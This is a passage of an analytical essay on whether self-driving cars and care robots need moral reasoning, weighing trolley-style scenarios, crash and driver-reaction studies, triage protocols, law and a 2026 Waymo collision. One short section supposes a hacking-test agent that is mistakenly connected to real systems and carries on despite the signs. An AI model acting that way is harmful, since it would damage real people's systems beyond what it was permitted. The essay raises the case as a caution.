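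The best-known collection of posed scenarios is the Moral Machine, an online game in which Edmond Awad and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people how self-driving cars should behave. Each scenario shows an unavoidable accident with two possible outcomes, and the player picks one. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez describe a scenario in which the brakes have failed. If the car goes straight, it will kill two men, a girl and a boy crossing on a red signal. If it swerves, it will kill three elderly people and a man crossing on green.

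The scenarios varied nine things. The potential victims could be humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally. The car could spare them by swerving or by staying on course. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) reports a total of 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer and the young over the old. They had only a slight preference for staying on course.

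Players had to accept one of the two outcomes, and this affected the results. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, in which Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally. The share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. When the two sides differed in age, 61.1% chose to treat them equally. The preference for people who obey the traffic rules weakened less, as 53.1% still wanted to spare them.

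It is less clear what happened to the preference for saving more people. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save as many lives as possible and only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks they swapped the two figures. If so, one of the survey's strongest results also depends heavily on the missing option.

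The option to treat people equally does not specify what a car should do. A car with no brakes still has to go somewhere, even if it treats five people and one person equally. Participants who chose equality may have wanted the car to stay on course or to choose at random, and these policies would kill different people.

### Dilemmas as tests

Awad described the survey as purely descriptive, but he and two of his coauthors also helped propose a voting system that would use such answers to automate a car's decisions. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using the answers this way. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a way of scoring a program on it. If the data are survey answers, a program scores well by agreeing with the respondents. Researchers who call the program ethical because of its score are wrongly treating people's opinions about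 morality as moral facts.

LaCroix thinks it is a category mistake to use a moral dilemma to check whether a program got the answer right, because a dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers instead compare dilemmas such as the switch and the footbridge to find out which difference between them explains why people judge them differently. They conclude that if you have certain intuitions, a particular difference explains them, but this doesn't show that any answer is correct.

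LaCroix's argument is convincing about the Moral Machine data but too sweeping about posed scenarios in general. Foot thought her tram case had a clear answer, and researchers can write other scenarios with clear answers, as Libert and colleagues did when they added the manager's permission to stop the chemical leak. Researchers can also test whether a model's verdicts are consistent with one another without assuming that any of them is correct. Changing one detail at a time to see what makes a difference is close to the use of thought experiments that LaCroix approves of.

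### A boy, a ball and a speed

Scheutz's self-driving car shows how much a scenario can leave out. A boy runs into the street after his ball, braking alone will not save him, and swerving will probably kill someone in a parked car. To put numbers on this, suppose the boy appears 10 metres ahead. The car starts to brake 0.2 seconds later and slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road. Its stopping distance is:

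d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay and a is the rate of braking.

| Speed | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | 4.3 m | about 6 m | Stops 4 m short of the boy |
| 40 km/h | 2.2 m | 7.7 m | just under 10 m | Stops just short of him |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 12.1 m | about 15 m | Hits him at about 32 km/h |

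At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car has 7.2 metres left when it starts to brake. It reaches the boy at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 7.2), which is about 8.8 metres per second, or 32 km/h.

If the car were travelling at 30 km/h, there would be no dilemma, even with the boy, the ball and the parked car in the same places. Someone, perhaps an engineer, a passenger in a hurry or the authority that set the speed limit, chose the car's speed before the boy appeared. The accident looks unavoidable because the scenario starts after that choice.

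The scenario also starts after the ball has appeared. The boy is chasing the ball, so it probably reaches the road before he does. Suppose the ball appears one second before him, and the car treats it as a sign that a child may follow. The car is then 24 metres away when it starts to react, and it stops with 9 metres to spare even at 50 km/h. The car needs good perception and a rule about balls, but it doesn't need to compare the value of two lives.

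Robinson and colleagues quote a group of experts advising the European Commission. The group regards a car's behaviour in a dilemma as acceptable by default if the car followed the main ethical and legal principles during the whole sequence of events that led to the crash.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, gives a further reason to doubt such cases. In a trolley case, the outcomes are certain and a collision is unavoidable, but the agent can still choose who suffers. He thinks the last two conditions rarely occur together on a road. If one of the car's systems fails, the others may well fail too, leaving the car unable to steer. If everything works and the car is moving slowly enough to have a choice, the harms are unequal, because hitting a pedestrian may kill them, while hitting a wall would only injure the passenger. If the car is moving fast enough to kill the passenger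 too, it probably has no time to choose.

At 50 km/h, Scheutz's car would reach the boy about half a second after it started to react. If its tyres gripped as well sideways as in braking, it could move about 1.1 metres to the side, barely enough to miss a child in the middle of its path. It would then hit the parked car at almost full speed, but the person inside would have some protection, unlike the boy.

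Himmelreich says only that the conditions *might* be inconsistent, since this depends on engineering facts. His argument is also weaker when both potential victims are pedestrians, because a car can be moving slowly enough to steer and still fast enough to kill whichever one it hits.

A real accident may involve nothing like a dilemma. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. LaCroix reports that the software apparently kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A better theory of whom to save would not have helped, because the software did not consistently identify her as a person.

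### Everyday driving

Himmelreich wants ethicists to pay more attention to ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view of the pavement. A human driver slows down by feel, but engineers have to specify how much the car should slow. The right amount depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely people are to be walking there at that time of day. Engineers could have the car copy human drivers instead, but Himmelreich cites evidence that drivers' willingness to stop for pedestrians varies with the pedestrians' age and race.

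Software also repeats the same driving habit in every car that runs it. Suppose that approaching crossings a little faster raises the chance of hitting someone from one in a billion to two in a billion. A person who drives over ten crossings a day for 50 years would add about a 1-in-5,500 chance of ever hitting anyone. A million cars running the same software, each also driving over ten crossings a day, would pass 3.65 billion crossings a year and hit three or four more people every year.

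The engineers in this example have traded some people's safety against other people's time, even though nobody faces a dilemma at the crossing. Money can distort this trade-off. Himmelreich points out that damages in American law depend partly on the victim's lost income, which gives manufacturers a reason to make cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

De Freitas and colleagues go further in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), arguing that driverless dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy at all. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* proposes testing the vehicles' common sense directly instead. People presume that a human driver who passes a standard driving test has the common sense to behave ethically in new situations, but automated vehicles probably should not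 get the same benefit of the doubt. Scheutz's scenario would make a reasonable test of this kind if it started a few seconds earlier and the question was whether the car slowed down for the ball.

Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases call for the wrong kind of answer, because they are about what one person should do, whereas a society whose members disagree has to settle on rules for everyone's cars. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues agree, but complain that he still calls this ethics. They distinguish the moral question "what shall I do?" from the political question "what shall we do?". For example, whether a late passenger should pay to override a car's safety settings is a moral question, while whether the law should allow it is a political one. The distinction helps in deciding who should answer, but what the question is called makes no difference to the person the car hits.

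### When not everyone can be safe

The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He rejects the claims that such cases are irrelevant because they will not happen, because they differ morally from real accidents or because they raise the wrong question. His definition of a trolley case, which Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues quote, has four conditions:

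- The vehicle must choose one of two actions.
- It knows what the consequences of each will be.
- Each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties.
- Nothing the vehicle can do would satisfy the interests of all of them.

Real driving seldom meets the first two conditions, as the critics say, but the other two can hold without them. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist as a lorry approaches in the other lane. The further the car moves from the cyclist, the safer the cyclist is and the greater the danger to the car's passengers. The car can take any position in a continuous range, and probably nobody will be hurt whichever it takes. It can also wait behind the cyclist, which delays the passengers. Still, the engineers who program its position in the lane are dividing a small risk between people whose interests conflict. A Google patent describes a car that positions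 itself in its lane to reduce its own risk.

Driving slowly does not avoid the problem. At 30 km/h, Scheutz's car would still hit a boy who appeared 5 metres ahead, at about 14 km/h. To stop for one who appeared 2 metres ahead, it could go no faster than about 15 km/h, and a five-kilometre journey would take 20 minutes instead of six at 50 km/h. Most people would probably reject such a limit on every street with parked cars. They would then be making a moral choice, possibly a reasonable one, to accept some risk to children in exchange for faster travel.

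Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) say in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that even a well-designed car cannot satisfy everyone's claim to safety in an unavoidable collision, or in a risky manoeuvre that sets passengers against other road users. It can do so in normal driving, for example by keeping a longer distance from cyclists. They compare the harder cases to a coffee machine that has one dose of sugar left for two customers, one of whom has dangerously low blood sugar. Making the machine transparent and accountable would not settle who should get the sugar.

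Yet Evans and colleagues deny that a machine can make ethical decisions. They want human experts to identify the morally relevant features beforehand and build in rules for dealing with them, so that the machine behaves as society expects. On their view, a car can be in a situation where people's claims conflict without needing to reason morally. So even a completely realistic dilemma would not establish Scheutz's conclusion.

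### Should the car simply brake?

Paulo and Kirchmair defend posed scenarios as a "laboratory of the mind", a phrase they take from the philosopher James Robert Brown. A simplified case isolates one moral question, just as a laboratory excludes influences that would confuse an experiment. In one of their own cases, an empty self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to save them is to send a very small car with one passenger into its path. The question is whether saving five people justifies using one person as an obstacle. They conclude that it does not, though they think a car may swerve to protect the larger group.

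They propose supporting a policy more strongly the better it fits both public preferences and serious moral theories, rather than simply adopting the majority's answers, with human rights as the tie-breaker. The public is divided on age, and so are the theories, since utilitarians might favour the young and Kantians would forbid the distinction. The right to equality breaks the tie, so the car should ignore age.

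Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral student, accepts much of this. However, he thinks laboratory scenarios are a poor basis for traffic policy. Current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Paulo and Kirchmair set aside the probability that a crash will kill someone when they defend trolley cases, but insist that probabilities matter when they advise policymakers.

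Hölzer's alternative is that a car should brake by default. Swerving exposes it to people it may not have detected, and leaving the road adds uneven ground and the danger of rolling over. He cites United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. It lets a car swerve only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
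- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to slow down unmanageably.

A car that followed these conditions would brake rather than swerve into the occupied parked car, and it would hit the boy at 32 km/h. By then it would have lost about 60% of its kinetic energy, whereas a car that swerved without braking would have lost almost none. Braking therefore helps whoever is in the way, even if the car has misjudged who that is.

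But "just brake" is itself a policy that needs a moral defence, as Robinson and colleagues point out. They ask whether it would be right to hit a child in the road when the car could have swerved into a wall. The policy generally favours passengers and people beside the road over people on it. Hölzer thinks this is often fair, because a trolley-like situation would most likely result from somebody breaking the law. That is a weak reason for letting the risk fall on a small boy who runs after a ball, because he is too young to deserve much blame. The stronger defence is that cars cannot yet predict the results of swerving well enough, though this defence will weaken as they improve.

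### What the experts chose

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 people who develop, deploy or regulate self-driving cars, or work in closely related fields. The interviewers presented two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend, finds two pedestrians in the road and must hit one of them. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car. If the car stays on course, the person inside will die, and if it swerves, it will kill a pedestrian on the pavement. The interviewers then varied the details to see whether the experts would change their minds.

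Thirteen experts kept their answers in both cases and eight changed both. Six changed only their answer about the bend, two changed only their answer about the boulder, and eleven wavered without committing to an answer. Seventeen cited saving more lives as a reason, and ten cited the rules of the road. In the boulder case, eight refused to sacrifice the pedestrian no matter how many people were in the car, because the passengers had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Three would have protected the occupant whatever the details. Because the follow-up questions differed from person to person, the numbers do not show which reasons matter most to experts in general.

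The remaining six gave answers that Milford and colleagues call evasive and that yielded no rich data. One said, "The car does not only have these two options." Another said that the car might brake in time, and that steering and braking are continuous. These are sensible objections to the question for an engineer to make. A car that takes bends slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see would have a good chance of stopping for the two pedestrians. An interview designed to find out which victim people prefer cannot use such answers, much as Malle and Scheutz's blame ratings gave no good option to people who thought a robot could not deserve blame.

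The boulder case is different, because no reasonable speed protects a car from a rock that lands directly in front of it. The experts' disagreement about it is better evidence that cars need a policy that people disagree about. But this scenario also makes both deaths certain, while a real car could brake before it hit the rock.

### Mistaking a real situation for a test

A machine could also make the opposite error and treat a real situation as one that somebody has made up. Suppose a company tests how well an agent can break into computer systems and tells it that everything it meets is simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet, so the systems are real. If the agent discounts the signs of this and carries on, it may harm real people, although no dilemma forced it to. An agent that often meets artificial scenarios needs to consider that the next one may have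 real victims, even if it has been told otherwise.

### What does the argument defeat?

The argument succeeds against Scheutz's car example. If the car drove more slowly or reacted earlier to the ball, it would not have to choose between the boy and the person in the parked car. The example therefore gives engineers a reason to improve the car's driving, but very little reason to give it moral reasoning. The argument also succeeds against anyone who treats the majority's answers to forced choices as correct.

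The care robot example is harder to dismiss, because connections fail and some patients will be in pain when they do. Its most contrived part is the robot's certainty that the drug is harmless. If the robot is only 99% sure, the conflict remains, and it also has to consider how much risk pain relief justifies. Uncertainty makes this case more difficult, whereas it made the two fatal outcomes in the car example less believable.

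The care robot's designers could prevent its dilemma by giving it a second supervisor to call, or by having a doctor approve a particular drug in advance, but an avoidable dilemma can still be real. Philosophers distinguish dilemmas that people bring on themselves from those that the world imposes on them. Someone who makes two incompatible promises is at fault, but she still has to break one. Similarly, if a car has been going too fast and a child is in front of it, its software must still respond in some way. Step 4 of the argument is therefore false whenever earlier mistakes have left a machine with only bad options.

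Step 5 is right that posed scenarios cannot establish a need for moral reasoning. Another reason is that Scheutz's general case rests on situations designers did not foresee. Once someone writes a dilemma down, designers can foresee it and choose a speed, a braking rule or a standing permission to deal with it. Written scenarios are therefore poor evidence about situations nobody has prepared for. Detailed records of what went wrong with machines in use, such as those from the investigation of Herzberg's death, would be better evidence of how often such situations occur and whether moral reasoning would have helped.

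## What do people do in emergencies, and is that the right standard for machines?

Scheutz asks what a human would do in the position of his care robot or self-driving car, and wants robots to decide at least partly as people do. Evidence about real emergencies helps answer his question but also complicates his proposal, because average drivers, careful drivers and people trained for emergencies do different things, and "a human" could mean any of them.

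### At the wheel

The usual figure for a surprised driver's reaction time is 1.5 seconds. In an influential 2000 review cited by Markkula et al. (2016), Marc Green estimated that drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to start braking for an event they fully expect, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights coming on ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering their path.

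At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before braking. If Scheutz's boy appeared 10 metres ahead, the car would reach him in 0.7 seconds. Even at 30 km/h, it would hit him before the driver touched the brake. So an average driver would probably do nothing in the time available, unless the ball had already served as a warning.

However, a single reaction time can mislead. Markkula and his colleagues studied recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, and found that drivers' responses depended on how urgent the situation was. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real conflicts often have no clear moment from which to measure reaction time. If a car ahead slows gradually, for example, the driver behind may take several seconds to brake without being slow to react.

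Drivers usually brake rather than steer. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) analysed 286 events recorded by cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars. The driver braked in 255 of them and steered in 31. The researchers judged that an escape path was feasible in 180 cases, so at least 149 drivers braked when they could have steered clear. Only 132 drivers glanced towards an escape path after noticing the danger.

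Braking was often good enough, since all but eight of the events were near-crashes. But these figures are not evidence that drivers typically compare their options and choose the best.

In recordings of real crashes, most drivers brake or steer. Older crash statistics seem to show that most drivers do neither. Sarkar and colleagues describe an analysis of a national crash database in which 68% of crashes involved no attempt to avoid the collision, but they distrust this figure because the database depends on witnesses and skid marks, and over 60% of drivers' responses were coded as unknown.

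Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, tested what drivers do when they are unsure how a situation will develop. The researchers work for either Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, or the University of Leeds. In a driving simulator, an oncoming car unexpectedly entered the participant's lane, at an angle that varied between participants. Drivers reliably took an escape path when it was fairly clear that the path would stay open. When the other car's course was uncertain, they were less decisive and usually crashed.

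Johnson and colleagues also warn against judging drivers with hindsight. Earlier researchers had called it irrational to swerve in the direction the other car was moving, because in their experiments the other car kept going and the swerve led to a collision. If the other car had stopped or turned back, the same swerve might have avoided the collision. A fair standard for a person or a machine has to depend on what the driver could have known at the time.

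### Dilemmas against the clock

None of these drivers had to choose between victims. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues studied such choices by putting 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car (*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, 2017). Obstacles came out of the fog, and participants used arrow keys to choose which of two lanes to drive in. The obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups. There was usually one in each lane, but sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had one or four seconds to choose and could not brake.

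When participants had four seconds to decide, they chose quite consistently. A model that gave each obstacle a single "value of life" predicted about 92% of their choices. With one second, the same kind of model predicted 81%, and the differences between the values shrank by half.

Sütfeld and colleagues used the trials with an empty lane to estimate how often people made mistakes, since hitting the only obstacle was presumably an accident. Participants hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and 12.0% when they had one. The pairings were balanced, so each condition probably had only about 100 such trials, and the percentages represent roughly three mistakes and 12. Participants with one second also changed lanes into the more valuable obstacle, so they were not simply failing to move.

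The researchers conclude that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly", and that software may do better when time is short. They also say that a car's ethics should be based on what people decide in the same context. These claims conflict, because a real crash involves extreme time pressure, and a car that copied decisions made under that pressure would copy the mistakes too. It makes more sense to use what people choose when they have time to think, though that no longer describes what a driver does in an emergency.

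In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) tested 32 drivers in a simulator with a full-sized car. The drivers came round a foggy bend at 45 mph and had about two seconds before they would hit five pedestrians on a crossing. For half the drivers there was one pedestrian to the left, and for the other half the left side was clear.

Only 43% of the first group steered towards the one pedestrian and spared the five, whereas 89% of participants in an earlier virtual-reality version of the trolley problem sacrificed one person to save several. In the second group, drivers could avoid the five pedestrians without hitting anyone, but only 10 of the 16 (62.5%) did so. The other six can hardly have thought it right to run over five people when the other lane was empty. This suggests that the first group's result does not show people abandoning their principles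 under pressure.

The gap between the two groups is only about three drivers, which could easily be chance. All the drivers also had instructions to stay in the right-hand lane, which may have made some slower to leave it. Samuel and colleagues cite evidence that 85% of drivers can respond to a hazard like this within 1.4 seconds, which leaves 0.6 of the two seconds to steer out of the way. The experiment therefore shows that two seconds is often too short to carry out a choice, but it provides little evidence about which choice the drivers would have made.

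Habit matters as well. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, had 31 students drive towards a bus and a truck in the opposite lane. When the student was two seconds away, the rear vehicle pulled out to overtake. The researchers counted sparing the bus as the less harmful choice, because it could carry more people. Depending on which vehicle was in front, this generally meant either going right or straight on, or turning left. The percentages who spared the bus were:

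| Time for which both vehicles were visible | By going right or straight on | By turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

Averaged over the two arrangements, the figures are 44%, 74% and 61%, so more time helped only up to a point. Direction made a larger difference. On average, 80% spared the bus when they could do so by going right or straight, and 40% when they had to turn left. American drivers keep to the right, and participants swerved right about twice as often as left, so a car that learned its ethics from these students would partly be learning a driving habit.

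Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared six ways of presenting traffic dilemmas, which varied in how abstract they were, whether they used virtual reality and how much time they allowed. The method did not strongly influence people's choices. Average drivers may therefore have fairly stable views about whom a car should spare, but often fail to act on them when they have only a second or two.

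### Professionals and rescuers

People who deal with emergencies for a living do better, though seldom by reasoning through their options. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. In over 80% of these, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually went with it. Fewer than 12% showed signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side.

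When a case was unusual, commanders tended to consider one option at a time. In one of Klein's examples, a woman had fallen from a road bridge and was lying across the supports of a sign below. The officer in charge imagined lifting her with one kind of harness and saw why it would not work, then imagined another and rejected that too. He then thought of a ladder belt, could see no problem with it, and used it without asking which of the three was best.

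This is a problem for Scheutz's view that people settle such cases by explicit moral reasoning. A commander who sends a crew to search for people before protecting the building is acting on a moral priority, but has usually learned it so thoroughly that they no longer need to reason about it. Scheutz could reply that carers often have minutes rather than seconds, and that the commanders once learned their priorities explicitly. Both points are fair, but they imply that explicit reasoning matters more in training and in slow cases than in an emergency.

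Recognition can also mislead, because it depends on long experience of similar cases and an unfamiliar case may look like a familiar one. Klein's experts were good partly because they noticed when their expectations failed. In another of his examples, an officer was fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had too little effect and the room was too hot. He ordered his crew out, and the floor soon collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. A machine that recognised situations as quickly as he did would have stayed inside if it could not tell when its expectations had failed.

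Recognition cannot explain everyone who acts well, because many rescuers have no training. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (2014), David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published interviews with 51 recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which honors civilians who risk their lives to save others. They asked other people to rate how intuitive or deliberate each decision sounded. The raters judged the decisions to be overwhelmingly intuitive, even when the rescuer would have had time to think.

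The study shows that people can act well in an emergency without deliberating. But because it covers only people who received medals, it leaves out those who followed an intuition to run away, so it does not show that intuition generally leads to good conduct. Rescuers may also leave out their doubts when they tell the story, since "I just acted" sounds more modest than an account of weighing the risks.

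The medal honours people for risking their lives, but a robotic car, as Scheutz notes, does not have to take its own destruction into account. Most people think a bystander may refuse to enter a burning house, because nobody has to give up their life for a stranger. A robot does not have this excuse, so people could reasonably require it to do what they would only admire in a human. But this argument does not justify risking the lives of a car's passengers or the care of other patients who depend on the same robot.

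### Triage and decisions made in advance

Paramedics at a disaster sometimes have to leave one person in order to save another, and they do not work out the ethics on the spot. Many use a protocol called START, which a Californian fire department and hospital devised in the 1980s. It is meant to take less than a minute per patient:

1. Anyone who can walk can wait.
2. If a patient is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. If breathing does not start, the rescuer marks the patient as dead or beyond help and moves on. If it does start, the patient needs immediate treatment.
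3. A patient who takes more than 30 breaths a minute needs immediate treatment.
4. So does a patient with poor circulation, for instance one with no pulse at the wrist.
5. So does a patient who cannot follow a simple instruction. Everyone else can wait a little longer.

The second step contains a hard moral choice. On an ordinary day, a paramedic would try to resuscitate someone who had stopped breathing. At a disaster, this would occupy a rescuer for many minutes, with little chance of success, while other people bled to death. The protocol's designers made this choice beforehand, when they had time to discuss it, so the paramedic only has to establish the facts.

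People can find and correct a fault in a written protocol much more easily than they could correct the habits of thousands of individual rescuers. For example, a child's heart often keeps beating for a while after the child stops breathing, so a later version of the protocol for children tells rescuers to check for a pulse and give five breaths before moving on.

Triage is therefore a better model for a machine than a driver's reflex. It shows that people can accept a life-and-death rule made in advance, and that whoever applies the rule doesn't need to reason about it. A doctor's standing order for the care robot's painkiller would work the same way. But START sorts patients by how urgently they need help and whether help is likely to work, and there is no comparable medical reason for a car to choose one healthy pedestrian over another.

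### What the law excuses

Courts have long recognised that people choose badly in emergencies. Under the sudden-emergency doctrine in American law, someone who faces an unexpected danger they did not cause only has to act as a reasonable person might in the same emergency. They are not negligent for missing the best option when they had no time to look for it.

A famous example is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, a 1941 New York case. An armed robber fleeing his pursuers had jumped into a taxi. The terrified driver braked and leapt out while the taxi was still moving, and the cab mounted the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that the driver had not been negligent, although with time to think he could surely have found a safer way out.

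The doctrine does not protect people who cause the emergency themselves or should have seen it coming. A driver who speeds past a school cannot claim surprise as a defense when a child runs out. Some American states no longer give juries a separate instruction about emergencies. Colorado's supreme court abolished that instruction in 2013 because the ordinary negligence rule already requires jurors to consider the circumstances.

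None of this transfers easily to a machine. The court excused the taxi driver because he was frightened and had only a moment to act. The engineers who decide how a car responds are neither frightened nor short of time, and the car itself feels no fear. But engineers can't foresee everything and a car may have poor information, and a court could reasonably take that uncertainty into account.

In 2017, the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving said that a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and the commission thought it would be hard to turn such judgements into a general rule or a program in advance. It concluded that nobody can program a vehicle to resolve true dilemmas between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical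 doubt.

The commission's reasoning depends on the difference between a justification, which shows that an action was right or at least permissible, and an excuse, which accepts that the action was wrong but does not blame the person for it. A rule for machines needs a justification, and showing that a court would forgive a driver does not provide one. The best reason to reject Scheutz's question as a guide to what a car should do is that "a human driver would have done the same" may be only an excuse.

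But a car's software will respond somehow, so refusing to write a rule for dilemmas does not avoid the problem. The commission partly accepted this. It prohibited choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex, and said that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not. It also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

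### Is a programmed response premeditated?

The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in *The ethical dilemma of self-driving cars* (2015) that programming changes the moral character of a crash. He imagines a car boxed in on a motorway when a heavy object falls off the truck in front. It can hit the object, or swerve into a motorcycle on one side or a large car on the other. The argument is:

1. If a human driver swerves and kills the motorcyclist, people understand this as a reaction, not a deliberate decision.
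2. A programmer who tells a car to swerve in such cases has time to think and knows that someone may die.
3. People rightly judge a deliberate decision to harm someone more harshly than a reaction.
4. So the same movement that people would forgive in a driver looks more like premeditated homicide in a programmed car.

Sütfeld and colleagues also contrast drivers with engineers, who have time to prepare, but they see that preparation as an advantage. They point out that people generally do not blame a driver who chooses badly with incomplete knowledge and a fraction of a second to act. Engineers can base an algorithm on years of research and debate, and because it may run in millions of cars, they should expect even very rare situations to occur. On this view, leaving the response to chance would be worse than planning it.

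Human reactions are not always as innocent as Premise 1 makes them sound, because people can train them. Johnson and colleagues report one experiment in which drivers crashed much more often in their first simulated emergency than in the next seven, and another in which drivers reacted faster when an emergency was repeated. A driving instructor who teaches pupils to brake hard and stay in their lane also decides in advance what they will do in a crash. Nobody calls this premeditated homicide, even though a pupil may someday hit a child whom a swerve would have saved.

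Lin could answer that the instructor teaches a general habit and never picks a victim, but a programmer can do the same by having the car brake in its lane. A programmer who instead has the car look for the person whose death would do the least harm is targeting someone. Lin's own example of such targeting is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. If it hit the one wearing a helmet because she was more likely to survive, it would penalise her for being careful.

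The argument therefore succeeds against software that selects people by their features, but is much weaker against rules about how to brake or steer. Engineers who write a braking rule still know that, across a million cars, it will sometimes lead to a death that another rule would have prevented. They owe the public a good reason for it, as do people who write triage protocols or set speed limits, but foreseeing that a generally safe rule will fail someone is different from intending to kill them.

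Much driving software now learns its responses from data, so in many cases nobody wrote the instruction that moved the wheel. This weakens the charge of premeditation, but the response is still not a reflex that nobody could have examined. Unlike a human driver, who has no way to find out beforehand what they will do, a company can run its software through thousands of simulated emergencies before selling any journeys. If the company finds that the car tends to swerve towards cyclists and does not correct this, the response is no longer an accident of training.

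### The collision in Santa Monica

A recent case shows how much a safety comparison depends on which human driver the company chooses. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, as she ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

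The difference matters because a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one moving at 6 mph. The post gives the result but not the calculation. If both the car and the modelled driver braked at 8 metres per second squared, the driver would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car, which is a believable advantage for a computer over an attentive person.

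Waymo's description of the driver fits its NIEON model, which represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict (Waymo, 2022). This is a higher standard than the typical human driver (Waymo, 2022), who may be tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo researchers have also used NIEON to judge how well the car responds to other people's dangerous driving, simulating 16 conflicts based on fatal collisions in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026). The Waymo system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, and the NIEON model removed 84%.

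However, an attentive driver is not necessarily a careful one. Waymo compared how its car and a person would react "in this same situation", which presumably means at the same speed and with the child already running out. A careful driver might have approached more slowly. Five days after the collision, NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It notes that the car was within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's post mentions only one of these warning signs, the SUV.

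Driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. Over a given distance, the same braking reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. For the Waymo car, this reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car travelling at 15 mph has a squared speed of 225, so the same braking would have stopped it before it reached the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. On these figures, the lower speed would have helped her more than the computer's quarter-second advantage over an attentive person.

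It is unclear whether the car was speeding. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that it probably was, moments before the crash, because the limit in school zones is 15 mph. But it also reports that federal investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no evidence of speeding. According to the article, their preliminary findings confirm that the car detected the child and braked heavily, which supports Waymo's account of its reaction. The findings do not establish whether the car should have been driving more slowly, and the NTSB had still not determined the probable cause of the crash by September 2026.

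Waymo has since introduced a model that could help answer this question. ReD, developed with researchers at Delft University of Technology, simulates a "careful and competent" driver (Waymo, 2026). Many older models cover only last-second reactions, but ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. To test the Santa Monica collision properly, researchers would have to start the simulation before the child appeared and let the model set its own speed. Since Waymo helped build the model and would benefit from a good result, someone outside the company should run the test too.

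### Which human should a machine match?

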